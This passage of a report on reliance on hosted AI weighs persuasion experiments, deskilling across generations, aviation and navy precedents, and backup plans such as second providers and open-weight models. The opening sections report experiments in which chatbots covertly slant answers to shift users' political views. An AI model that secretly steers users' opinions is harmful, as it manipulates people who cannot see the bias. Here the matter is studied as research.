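Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete studies, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". But Pennsylvania has about 4% of the US population, so if the 100,000 people in the example were spread evenly across the country, only about 4,000 would live there. At a 1% success rate, winning over 20,000 would take 2 million Pennsylvania users who start out supporting the other side.

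Democracies have long lived with national newspapers and broadcasters that also give millions of people the same slant, but anyone can read a newspaper's front page and object to it. A chatbot's answers are private, so outsiders have to test the system themselves, which can be difficult, as the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 illustrates.

### Rival sources and longer periods

Participants in Velez's experiment could still read the news, talk to friends and use other chatbots. The small effect therefore already reflects whatever those sources did to counteract the slant, unlike the effects measured in the one-session experiments.

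Other chatbots are less useful for correcting an assistant's slant if they lean the same way. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda on chatbot design, notes that most larger models lean slightly to the left on average. That needn't be deliberate, but a user who checks one such model against another could mistake a shared bias for independent confirmation. None of the experiments described here gave people two assistants with opposite slants, so they don't show how far competition protects users.

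This evidence only partly addresses the objection about short follow-up. The one-month result comes from open persuasion, which is the stronger kind. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but dropped it because the initial effect was small. Their weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew with repetition. Eight weeks is still short compared with the years many people will spend using these products, and a provider could slant answers on many subjects instead of one.

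### If users find out

A provider caught slanting its answers could lose influence as well as customers. Experiments with warnings give some idea of how much influence it would lose.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party, then had all of them discuss an economic misconception with it (*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*). Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a model, and warned some of them that models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively (*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*). Two of the studies already described also tested warnings.

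| Experiment | Warning | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted autocomplete (Williams-Ceci's team, in Dolan) | The suggestions are biased | No reduction in influence |
| Book shopping (Salvi and colleagues) | Some books are promoted, with "Sponsored" labels | Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which could be chance |
| Economic misconceptions (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | ChatGPT is biased against your party | 28% less persuasion |
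| Political topics (Orchinik and Rand) | Models can be prompted to persuade | 48% less persuasion |

In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Naaman said his team had warned people before and after writing, and "nothing helped". Warnings may work better in a conversation because people can argue back. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that participants who had seen the strongest warning wrote and argued more. Autocomplete gives people nothing to argue with, and if their opinions follow from what they have written, knowing about the bias may come too late. The book buyers probably had no view to defend.

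Users get no specific warning when a provider silently changes a model. But Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as one that also disclosed which side the model would take, so a general warning given in advance could be useful. Warnings may also weaken honest persuasion, however. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was instructed to stay truthful and argue for the consensus among economists, and people who heard it was biased were less likely to accept the correction.

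The number of customers a provider would lose is harder to estimate. People with Velez's slanted chatbot rated it 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages, though the weekly payments gave them a reason to stay. A subtle slant alone would therefore probably drive away few users. An employee or auditor who published the hidden instruction would be a greater risk to the provider, but none of the experiments tested how users would react to that.

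## Whether younger generations are more exposed

The experiments described so far lasted from a few minutes to a few months, but a career can last forty years. Over that time, everyone who learned a job without AI will retire, and their replacements may never have done it that way.

### Skills that later workers may never learn

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed industrial plants in which a computer controlled the process while a human operator watched, ready to take over if something went wrong. The operators of these early systems had previously run the process by hand. Bainbridge reported some concern that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

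Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience. Practical knowledge develops only when people use it and see whether it works, so operators who learn the theory without exercises probably won't understand or remember much of it. They would also need more skill than usual when they took over, because something has probably gone wrong if a plant needs manual control.

This argument is about what could happen, and Bainbridge offered no data comparing one generation of operators with the next. The paper also contains an anecdote that gives some reason for optimism. At one automated plant, night-shift operators switched the process to manual control unless managers were there to stop them, apparently because they liked using their skills.

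### Forty years of even hiring

Suppose a firm has 400 staff, all of whom can do their job without AI. Everyone joins at 25 and retires at 65, and the firm has equal numbers at every age, so ten people retire each year and ten join. From now on, newcomers learn to do the job only with a hosted model. After t years, the share of staff who can work unaided is

1 − t/40.

| Years from now | Share who can work unaided | Age of the youngest who can |
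|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25 |
| 10 | 75% | 35 |
| 20 | 50% | 45 |
| 30 | 25% | 55 |
| 40 | 0% | Nobody can |

The fallback looks sound for years. A manager who asked around after a decade would find that three-quarters of the staff could manage without the model. But the firm could already be in trouble if its work has a critical threshold, like that of the invented dispatch desk, whose staff must handle an average of 90 units a day each. Suppose the older staff can still handle 100 units unaided and the newcomers only 60. Then

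average unaided output = 100 × (1 − t/40) + 60 × (t/40) = 100 − t.

The desk's output without the model drops below 90 just after the tenth year. If the provider had an outage in year five, the desk would average 95 units and answer every call, so its managers might reasonably conclude they had nothing to worry about.

The share of skilled staff can also mislead if the firm hires fewer people. If it takes on five newcomers a year instead of ten, after ten years it has 300 older staff and 50 newer ones, so 86% can work unaided, compared with 75% at the higher hiring rate. But the firm has the same 300 skilled people in both cases and has trained nobody to replace them.

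The example assumes that no newcomer ever learns to work alone, which is surely too pessimistic. If 30% of them learn anyway, the skilled share never falls below 30%. However, the share may fall faster than the example suggests, since many people leave an occupation long before 65. The firm could also start teaching the skill again. This would be fairly easy in year ten, but by year thirty every possible teacher would be at least 55.

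### How much younger people use AI

Young adults were early and heavy users of chatbots. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2025 that nearly half of the messages adults sent to ChatGPT came from people under 26. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

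Young adults use AI heavily, but Pew's survey found that they are also the age group most likely to expect it to be bad for society and for themselves (McClain, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that their concern is growing and that they worry AI will take jobs. This wariness might lead some of them to keep practising skills without AI, but people often go on using products they distrust.

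Heavy use also doesn't show that people couldn't manage without the tool, as in the example of the accountant's calculator. A survey could get closer to measuring dependence by asking people which of last week's tasks they could have finished without the tool, although people are often poor judges of this.

Some people do say they worry about their skills, as the heavy users in the South Korean study did. *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026) describes a much larger Anthropic study of more than 80,000 responses. Students, teachers and academics were particularly likely to say both that AI helped them learn and that they feared losing mental abilities. Tradespeople also often mentioned learning from AI, but hardly any had this fear. Since teachers share the students' concern, it may have more to do with the kind of work people do than with their age.

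Employers give young people another reason to use AI. In *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*, Greathouse (2026) cites a 2026 survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers in which more than a third of entry-level jobs required AI skills, nearly three times the share in autumn 2025. BHEF, a US network of business and university leaders, reports in *AI's Impact on Early Talent* that 77% of entry-level workers say their employers expect more of them because of AI. It adds that entry-level workers have fewer opportunities to develop skills. A beginner who has to match an experienced colleague's output from the first month will find it hard to justify working more slowly without AI.

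### Fewer first jobs

People who aren't hired can't learn on the job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for US employers, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month through June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, and compared the two most exposed fifths with the other three.

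Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in the less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Young employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

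The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It appeared mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it more to support their own work.

*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the research, distinguishes codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, learned through practice and from colleagues. Employment fell among young workers in jobs that rely heavily on codified knowledge and rose among experienced workers in jobs that rely more on tacit knowledge. This pattern could reduce the future supply of skilled workers, because today's experienced workers acquired much of their tacit knowledge in junior jobs.

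### Whether AI is the cause

Critics of the payroll research have offered other explanations. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google pointed to interest rates, and others blamed remote work, the pandemic, or overhiring by technology companies. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo argued in June 2026 that young people struggle because employers in general are neither hiring nor firing much.

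Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer some of these. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They are less able to rule out other causes linked to education, since the gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. Part of the gap also predates generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

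Other researchers disagree about how badly young people are doing:

| Source | Who or what it covers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Graduating into Disruption* | New US graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees | Initial employment down 5 percentage points and earnings down 13% |
| Fairlie and Wu | US graduates aged 22 to 25, summer 2026 | No significant rise in unemployment |
| EPI | Occupations that young US graduates tend to enter | Job growth |

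*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses a national household survey to compare graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years, because it always rises in summer. The paper finds no significant increase in unemployment, even after adding people who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a US research group, also mentions the worry that graduates end up in jobs that don't need a degree.

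These findings don't necessarily conflict. If an accounting graduate takes a job in a shop, unemployment doesn't rise, but accounting firms have one fewer trainee. Fairlie and Wu also averaged over graduates in all subjects, which could hide a decline among those with the most exposed degrees. For a study of lost skills, the occupation people enter matters more than whether they are employed.

SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year, so AI can hardly account for a decline that began much earlier. All4Ed (2026), an education group, summarises research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland showing that young graduates' chances of finding a job have been falling for decades.

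The broadest estimate comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report says most of the missing workers were never hired, and names higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

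The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on assuming that the old trend would have continued. The report's figures on job advertisements are more modest but more relevant to training. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was between 3% and 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. If entry-level jobs normally made up 40% of postings, their share would have been 37% to 39% that year. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

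Job prospects for young workers in AI-exposed occupations have probably worsened, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause. Someone who wasn't hired as a trainee in 2024 missed the same experience whether the reason was AI or high interest rates, but the cause affects how long the problem will last. If interest rates were the cause, hiring should recover as they fall, and firms can make up for a few years of low recruitment. AI would give employers a lasting reason to hire fewer beginners.

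### A model of how skill passes between generations

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that automation can slow the spread of skill even if no beginner loses a job. In Ide's economic model, everyone works first as a novice and then as an expert. Experts differ in skill, and a novice who works beside an expert becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. To produce anything, an expert needs someone or something to carry out a fixed set of routine tasks. Machines do some of these tasks better than novices but cannot do the rest.

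Novices want to work for the best experts because it will raise their later earnings. They have no savings, and nobody will lend against a skill they can't inspect or repossess. Novices can therefore pay for good training only by accepting low wages or, at most, working for free.

Suppose an economy has 100 experts and 100 novices, and each expert's work involves five tasks. At first machines can do one of them, so each expert who produces needs four novices. The 25 best experts employ all 100 novices, and the other experts can't afford to hire anyone. Once machines can do two more tasks, each expert who produces needs only two novices, so the 50 best experts employ all 100.

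Output rises at once, because machines do the extra tasks better and twice as many experts are producing. But half the novices now learn from someone who previously wasn't good enough to hire anybody. The best expert's methods also spread more slowly, passing to 2 people in the next generation, 4 in the one after and 8 in the third, instead of 4, 16 and 64. Skill still improves with each generation, but at a lower rate.

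Ide proves that this slowdown can leave present and future generations worse off in total, despite the initial gain. Novices would pay to keep their places with the best experts, but they have no money. The experts have little reason to consider what the lost training would have been worth to the novices and to everyone they would later have taught.

AI can also have the opposite effect in this model and spread skill faster. If it saves enough supervision that an expert can run three projects at once, with two novices on each, that expert trains six people instead of four. New kinds of work that need novices would also help. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the harmful version better, but this judgement is tentative because little is known about where displaced beginners go. Anecdotal reports suggest that some graduates now join smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

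The assumption that people learn by working beside experts has some support. Ide cites research at a large US company, where young software engineers received more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues and later wrote better code. The assumption that every novice ends up as good as their mentor is a simplification, and Ide relaxes it in an extension.

The machines in Ide's example never fail, but a cutoff is easy to add. Without machines, each expert needs five novices, so 100 novices can support only 20 experts. A cutoff before the advance in automation would have reduced the number of experts at work from 25 to 20. After the advance, it reduces the number from 50 to 20. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that novices can do by hand the tasks that machines have always done for them, which Bainbridge doubted.

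Ide also describes two related models. Garicano and Rayo consider a single expert and a single novice, and ask whether training is still worthwhile for both when AI is available. If AI can do the routine work, the novice has less to offer in return for being taught. Acemoglu and co-authors show how AI agents can replace people's effort to learn and so reduce the stock of public knowledge. That would also harm people who never use AI, because they rely on the same knowledge.

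### Why older people may be just as exposed

For the next decade or so, a workforce's ability to cope without AI will depend mostly on people who trained without it. Suppose that after ten years these older workers make up three-quarters of the staff at the dispatch desk, but are out of practice and handle only 80 units a day unaided instead of 100. Their decline lowers average unaided output by 15 units. The newcomers, who handle only 60, lower it by 10. By year thirty, when newcomers make up three-quarters of the staff, the older workers lower it by 5 units and the newcomers by 30. Deskilling among older workers is therefore the more urgent risk, but never-skilling among younger ones could eventually do more damage.

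Younger people may also learn more from AI than the more pessimistic accounts assume. Eric So, a professor at MIT, thinks workplace knowledge is at risk, particularly among younger workers, but he also recommends setting up chatbots as tutors that help people solve problems without giving them the answers (Stackpole, *‘AI gravity’ is pulling you toward dependency. Here’s how to push back*). The trials with Turkish pupils and trainee endoscopists suggest that never-skilling depends a good deal on how schools and employers use AI in training.

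Sam Gilbert, a cognition researcher at University College London, doubts that AI will cause widespread deskilling. In an interview with Pillay, Gilbert points out that people raised similar fears about television and Google. Maps gave people less reason to memorise routes, but they can still memorise one if they need to. This is a good reply to the claim that AI damages people's basic mental abilities, but a weaker one to worries about professional skills. Someone with a good memory who has never audited a company's accounts still can't do so tomorrow, and may need years to learn.

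Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, argues the opposite in the same article. Companies assume that people will be expert enough to tell whether AI is right, yet "we're killing the path to become an expert". If Buçinca is right, the next generation will also be worse at noticing unannounced changes, because people who have never done the work have little to compare the output with.

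Younger people may find it easier to switch tools. Someone who has used several chatbots since school could probably start using another in an afternoon, while a colleague who has learned only one AI feature in one office program might take weeks. Switching easily would help if a single provider withdrew its service, but not if a government order covered every provider.

Older people may depend on AI without choosing it or knowing about it. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults in the same Pew survey read AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Since 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read the summaries but don't use a chatbot. It is unclear how many of them are older. Losing the summaries would do little harm, since the ordinary search results are still underneath. A retired person could be harmed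 more by losing a hosted model that their pension provider uses to answer letters or their clinic uses to sort urgent messages. They can't choose another model or do its work themselves.

### What a cohort study would have to measure

To learn whether younger generations are more exposed, researchers would have to compare people at the same stage of their careers who had used different amounts of AI during training, and follow them for years. Pillay notes that such long-term data on the effects of AI do not yet exist. Testing young and old workers at a single point in time can't settle the question, because a 25-year-old is usually worse at a job than a 50-year-old, with or without AI.

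The best comparison would come from employers that introduce AI at some sites before others, preferably in random order, because trainees who choose to work without AI are likely to differ from the rest in motivation. Where every site already has AI, researchers could look for old records of unaided work, such as exam results or the error rates of earlier trainees. These records become more valuable each year, as beginners who have never used AI become harder to find.

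The main measurement should be the share of people who can do the job to a minimum standard without AI, since an average can hide how many fall below it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 90% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 200 people in each group. If a third dropped out over the years, the researchers would have to recruit about 300 for each group, far more trainees than most single employers take on. They would also need to track why people left. METR's experience with programmers suggests that those most reluctant to work without AI would be the most likely to refuse the test.

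Researchers should repeat each test after several days of practice without AI. Someone who fails at first but passes the retest was only rusty, which an employer could plan for, while someone who fails both times probably never learned the skill. The researchers should also give the tests to older staff to measure deskilling, and record which tasks each trainee did by hand and who supervised them. Ide argues that researchers should track which firms and mentors young workers get, because the number of entry-level jobs could stay the same while the training in them got worse.

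## How individuals and organisations can prepare

People who have to decide now what backups to keep can't wait for a study that follows trainees for years. Their options range from doing some work by hand to running a spare model on their own computers. Each option covers only some failures, and researchers have tested hardly any of them in a real cutoff.

### Trying the task first

The simplest habit is to attempt a task alone before asking a chatbot. If this maintains people's skills, it should help during both outages and withdrawals. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested a version of this habit with 393 people in the United States. Participants read seven documents about a company's proposal for a town with contaminated water, then wrote an essay defending a decision. They had 10 or 30 minutes. Some had a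 chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for all or part of that time.

| When the chatbot was available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Among people given half an hour, those who started without the chatbot scored about a point higher, although none of the differences between individual groups was statistically significant. Among people given ten minutes, those who had to wait for the chatbot wrote the worst essays. Someone with a close deadline may therefore do worse by trying alone first.

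Given half an hour, people without the chatbot also recalled about three of the seven documents, compared with two for people who had it throughout. But the experiment covered only one piece of work, so it didn't test whether people who usually start alone do better on later tasks when AI is unavailable, which they would have to for starting alone to work as a hedge.

Asking an assistant for explanations may be an easier habit to adopt. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which reviews experiments on learning with AI, describes a supervised trial with 211 participants by Contractor and Reyes. Access to an assistant raised people's later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained most, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains when they no longer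 had access to it. But participants chose how to use the assistant, as they did in the fractions experiments of Liu and colleagues, so asking for explanations may not have caused the larger gains.

### Regular practice without AI

Regular practice without AI can maintain a skill. It also shows how much of the skill is left, which AI-assisted work can hide. In the game experiment reported in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, players who scored higher with the assistant tended to score lower without it (ρ = −0.31). An employer who used AI-assisted output to choose staff to take over if the AI became unavailable could easily choose the wrong people.

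Practising without AI can reduce output only slightly. If the invented worker who produces 150 units a day with AI and 80 without spends half a day each month working unaided, they lose 35 units, or about 1% of the month's output. However, nobody can keep up every skill this way. In the talk that Stackpole reports, Eric So of MIT advises people to identify and build the "signature skills" that define their value, such as reasoning or negotiating. The advice is sensible but untested. No AI experiment has established how often people need to practise, so the best evidence comes from older kinds of automation.

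### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades and still have to take over when it fails. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours.

The 16 pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) switched off. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. All had trained in an older method of radio navigation, but none still practised it, and only one used it to fly the test route without a significant error.

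A 1971 experiment found the same split among pilots who stopped flying for four months. Aviation rules reflect it. They allow a pilot to fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but set a six-month limit for flying on instruments, which is more mentally demanding. People mostly use language models for mental work, so their skills may need the more frequent practice.

Casner and colleagues also ran a test that resembles a silent change. They secretly disabled the warning system and gave each pilot a faulty altimeter, but left a working one elsewhere in the cockpit. Twelve of the 16 pilots followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they practised handling odd instrument readings in training did no better, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar faults. An office that rehearses the same two-hour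 outage every spring might likewise be unprepared for other failures.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, so following the automation closely may be a form of practice. Predicting a chatbot's answer before reading it would be similar, though nobody has shown that this preserves skill.

Manual control can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precise landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. This suggests that workers can maintain a manual skill by practising it, and that a firm may not be able to rely on a veteran who stopped years ago.

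Aviation regulators have tried to make practice in manual flying routine. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that airline policies should encourage manual flying (Werfelman, 2017), and in a later alert it asked airlines to build its advice on the subject into their policies, training and proficiency checks (FAA, 2022). EASA, the European regulator, also makes recommendations in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), but they are not mandatory. Airlines have been slow to follow. In a 2019 survey cited in AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*, only 36% of pilots said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions. If practice is hard to establish in an industry with simulators and strong regulators, an ordinary office will probably skip similar practice when work is busy.

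### The US Navy and the stars

The US Navy let a manual skill, celestial navigation, lapse and then tried to revive it. It involves measuring the angles of the sun and stars with a sextant to work out a ship's position. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the Navy's university training programme stopped teaching the skill in 2000 and the Naval Academy did so in 2006.

The US Navy brought back celestial navigation training for ships' navigators in 2011, after it began to worry about cyberattacks on satellite navigation, and the Naval Academy resumed teaching it in 2015. "The problem is, there's no backup," an instructor said in Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015). When an instructor asked a class of 20 midshipmen whether they had ever found their position by the stars, one raised her hand halfheartedly and another wavered, according to Michigan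 Public (2016).

The new lessons lasted three hours, with slides, homework and tests. Arneson adds that nearly 600 midshipmen gain some practical understanding on summer cruises. Critics thought this was too little. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Instill Fundamentals Seamanship and Navigation* complained that most Coast Guard sextants get more attention during property inventories than from officers on watch.

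The Navy's experience shows that an institution can restart teaching celestial navigation after a gap of about ten years if textbooks and some experienced people remain. It doesn't show that the fallback works, because these accounts include no test of whether the new officers could bring a ship home by sextant. Three hours of instruction probably teaches officers what the method is, but is far too little for them to rely on it in bad weather.

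### Keeping records and a model at home

Jeroen Vonk, who runs a technology website, listed every service behind the site and asked what would happen if each one disappeared. Vonk (2026), in *The third question nobody asks about their AI dependencies*, found that nearly everything would survive. The articles are plain text files with an offline copy, and the site could move to another host in an afternoon. The exception was the language model, supplied by Anthropic. Without it, the articles would remain, but Vonk could not keep working the same way and had no alternative ready.

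Keeping one's own records protects finished work if a provider closes an account. Belo's staff lost their stored conversations this way. The records help users do further work only if they also cover the method, such as the prompts, source material and a few examples done by hand. This takes a few minutes per project. It doesn't prevent a provider from changing the system without notice, but it lets users compare new answers with old ones.

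A small open-weight model on a laptop protects against outages, withdrawals and silent changes, and it works without an internet connection. Vonk already makes images with a local model and points out that the remaining risk is a broken drive. Running a model locally requires a fairly powerful computer and some time to set up, and the answers are weaker than a leading hosted model's. How much weaker depends on the task, so the only reliable check is to use only the local model for a normal working day.

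### Ranking an organisation's dependencies

An organisation may use AI in dozens of places, so it first has to decide which ones matter. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes a five-step method for regulated firms such as British banks, which already have to show that their important services can survive disruption.

The first step is to list every AI component behind each important service. Firms often miss some because a supplier has built a model into a product or a project team has added one without telling anyone.

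In the second step, the firm ranks each component by how critical it is and how easily the firm could do without it. Shelby calls a component substitutable if another model or provider could take over within an acceptable time, and degradable if the service could revert to a simpler method, such as staff working by hand. If neither is possible, the component is irreducible.

| Tier | Importance to the service | Fallback | What the firm should do |
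|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | None | Tell the board, plan an exit, and work to create a fallback |
| 2 | High | Another model, or a simpler process | Rehearse the switch regularly |
| 3 | Low | None | Watch for staff starting to use it for critical work |
| 4 | Low | Another model | Apply ordinary checks |

The third step is to prepare for faults that leave the service running. Regulated firms set an impact tolerance, the most disruption they will accept, and usually measure it in hours of downtime. Shelby gives the example of a model that scores loan applications. When the lender moves into a new group of customers, the model's scores get worse, but availability monitoring shows no problem because every application is still scored on time. An unannounced update by the provider could have the same effect. Firms therefore need to decide in advance how many wrong answers count as a failure,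 and to check the answers as well as the uptime.

Shelby accepts that this is much harder with a hosted model, because the customer can't see inside it and the version may change without notice. The most practical check is for the firm to run a fixed set of test prompts with known answers at regular intervals. With about 290 prompts each time, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%. Detecting smaller falls takes thousands of prompts, as the earlier audit calculations showed. If the firm tests daily at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year to investigate.

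The test prompts should come from the firm's own work, since a restriction on one subject leaves answers on others unchanged. The firm should also keep them on its own computers. OpenAI gave customers about six months' notice that on November 30, 2026, it would close Evals, a tool they used for such tests, and a feature that stored their prompts.

### How cutting staff can destroy the fallback

Shelby's fourth step is to test whether each fallback would work in practice. Shelby argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". A human fallback needs enough staff who can still do the work without AI and do it often enough to stay competent, and Shelby calls a fallback that lacks them "fictional".

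One of Shelby's examples is an AI assistant that answers customers' first questions. It belongs in Tier 2 because the firm's contact centre could still handle all of those questions. But when the assistant works well, the firm is tempted to shrink the contact centre. If it does, the dependency moves towards Tier 1, even though the AI and the written plan for staff to take over haven't changed.

Suppose a firm's customers send 5,000 queries a day and each employee can answer 50, so the firm needs 100 people without AI. If an AI assistant takes over 4,000 queries, the firm needs only 20. Keeping the other 80 in reserve at £30,000 each would cost £2.4 million a year, so the firm may be tempted not to keep them, because doing so would cancel most of the saving that justified the assistant.

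A firm can plan for a worse service instead. If 1,500 of the daily queries are urgent, such as reports of stolen bank cards, 30 people can answer those while the other queries wait. The reserve is now ten people and costs £300,000 a year. The firm also needs a way to pick out urgent queries without the AI. All 30 people have to handle some urgent queries in normal times, because they may forget how if the assistant deals with every stolen card for three years.

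Firms can use real outages to test how well they work without AI. They can record how many queries staff answered during the last outage and how many customers gave up. For software teams, Thoughtworks suggests checking whether developers' speed halves as soon as the coding assistant goes down, which may indicate gaps in the firm's documentation and training. It also recommends simple automatic fallbacks, such as ordinary keyword search when an AI search fails.

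Shelby's method is a proposal, and its examples are hypothetical. Nobody has compared firms that used it with firms that didn't, and the tiers depend on judgement. Shelby suggests a numerical score for substitutability as a next step. Even without one, testing a fallback should reveal more than writing about it, because a failure such as a phone queue of 3,500 people would be hard to miss.

### A second provider

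Shelby's last step is to add up everything that relies on the same provider. A firm might use one company's model for its customer assistant, several office tools and the checks on new clients' documents. Perhaps none of these is critical alone, but the firm would lose them all at once if the provider withdrew the model. The obvious remedy is to use a second provider.

Suppose a provider is down 0.5% of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so that is

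0.005 × 8,760 ≈ 44 hours.

If a second provider is equally reliable and the two fail independently, both are down together for

0.005² × 8,760 ≈ 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes a year.

Now suppose that some shared cause also takes both down for a further 0.2% of the time. This adds

0.002 × 8,760 ≈ 17.5 hours.

| Providers the firm can use | Without service each year, independent faults only | With the shared cause added |
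|---|---|---|
| One | 44 hours | 61 hours |
| Two | 13 minutes | 17.7 hours |
| Three | 4 seconds | 17.5 hours |

The second provider is still well worth having, since it removes about 70% of the downtime. But a third provider exposed to the same shared cause prevents only 13 more minutes of downtime a year. The firm would do better to spend the money on something the shared cause can't affect.

The 0.2% is a made-up figure, but providers could fail together because of a shared cloud host, a government order, or a rush of users from a failed service to one that still works. If a fifth of ChatGPT's users moved to Gemini during an outage and used it about as much as its existing users do, Gemini's load would rise by 36%, based on Fortune's market shares for January 2026. On September 3, 2026, outages overlapped for 93 minutes, about seven times the yearly total expected for two providers that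 fail independently, though one such day could be a coincidence.

A second provider also helps when the first withdraws its service, if the firm has already signed the contract, passed any security review and adapted its prompts. Thoughtworks warns that automatic switching adds complexity and that the firm must test its system with each model. It suggests the simpler option of using the same model through another host. This protects against a failure of the host, but not against the developer withdrawing or changing the model. A second provider helps with silent changes mostly by offering a comparison. If two models that used to agree start giving different answers, the firm should check which one has changed.

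### An open-weight fallback

An open-weight model running on the firm's own computers avoids most of the shared causes of failure, including a surge in demand from other customers. It can still fail if the local power goes out or the only employee who understands it leaves.

The firm pays for chips and staff it may rarely need, and gets a model that is usually somewhat less capable than the best hosted ones. Governments also have to settle security disputes over open-weight models. The firm can limit the cost by preparing only for essential work. The contact centre in the example would need enough computing power for its 1,500 urgent queries a day rather than all 5,000.

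Renting an open-weight model from a host is cheaper than running it yourself, but the host can drop it. *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*, a notice from the data company Snowflake, listed two of OpenAI's open-weight models for removal from its service on May 1. Software that still requested them by name after that date would fail, and moving to another host would take customers some work. A host can also drop a closed model before its developer does. Snowflake planned to remove Claude Opus 4 on May 1 too, more than six weeks before Anthropic retired it.

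A spare model that has never been tested might not work when it is needed. A firm can score it on its standing test prompts, then move a day's real work to it without warning the staff. The switch would also reveal forgotten connections, such as a billing tool that accepts answers only in one provider's format. The case for an open-weight fallback still rests more on this reasoning than on records of firms that used one when a provider actually cut them off.

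### Fixed versions

Business customers can often choose a dated version of a model. OpenAI, for example, lists the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o separately. Staying on one version protects a customer from one important silent change, an update to the weights. However, the customer misses any improvements and has to test a new version when the provider retires the old one.

Other things that affect a model's answers can change even when its name stays the same. Fable 5 kept its name when Anthropic changed its safety classifiers in July and August 2026. Providers can also change which settings they accept. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that a new version of its API, dated October 21, 2026, no longer accepts three settings, including "temperature", which adjusts how random the answers are. Software that sends them to that version gets an error, which is at least easy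 to notice.

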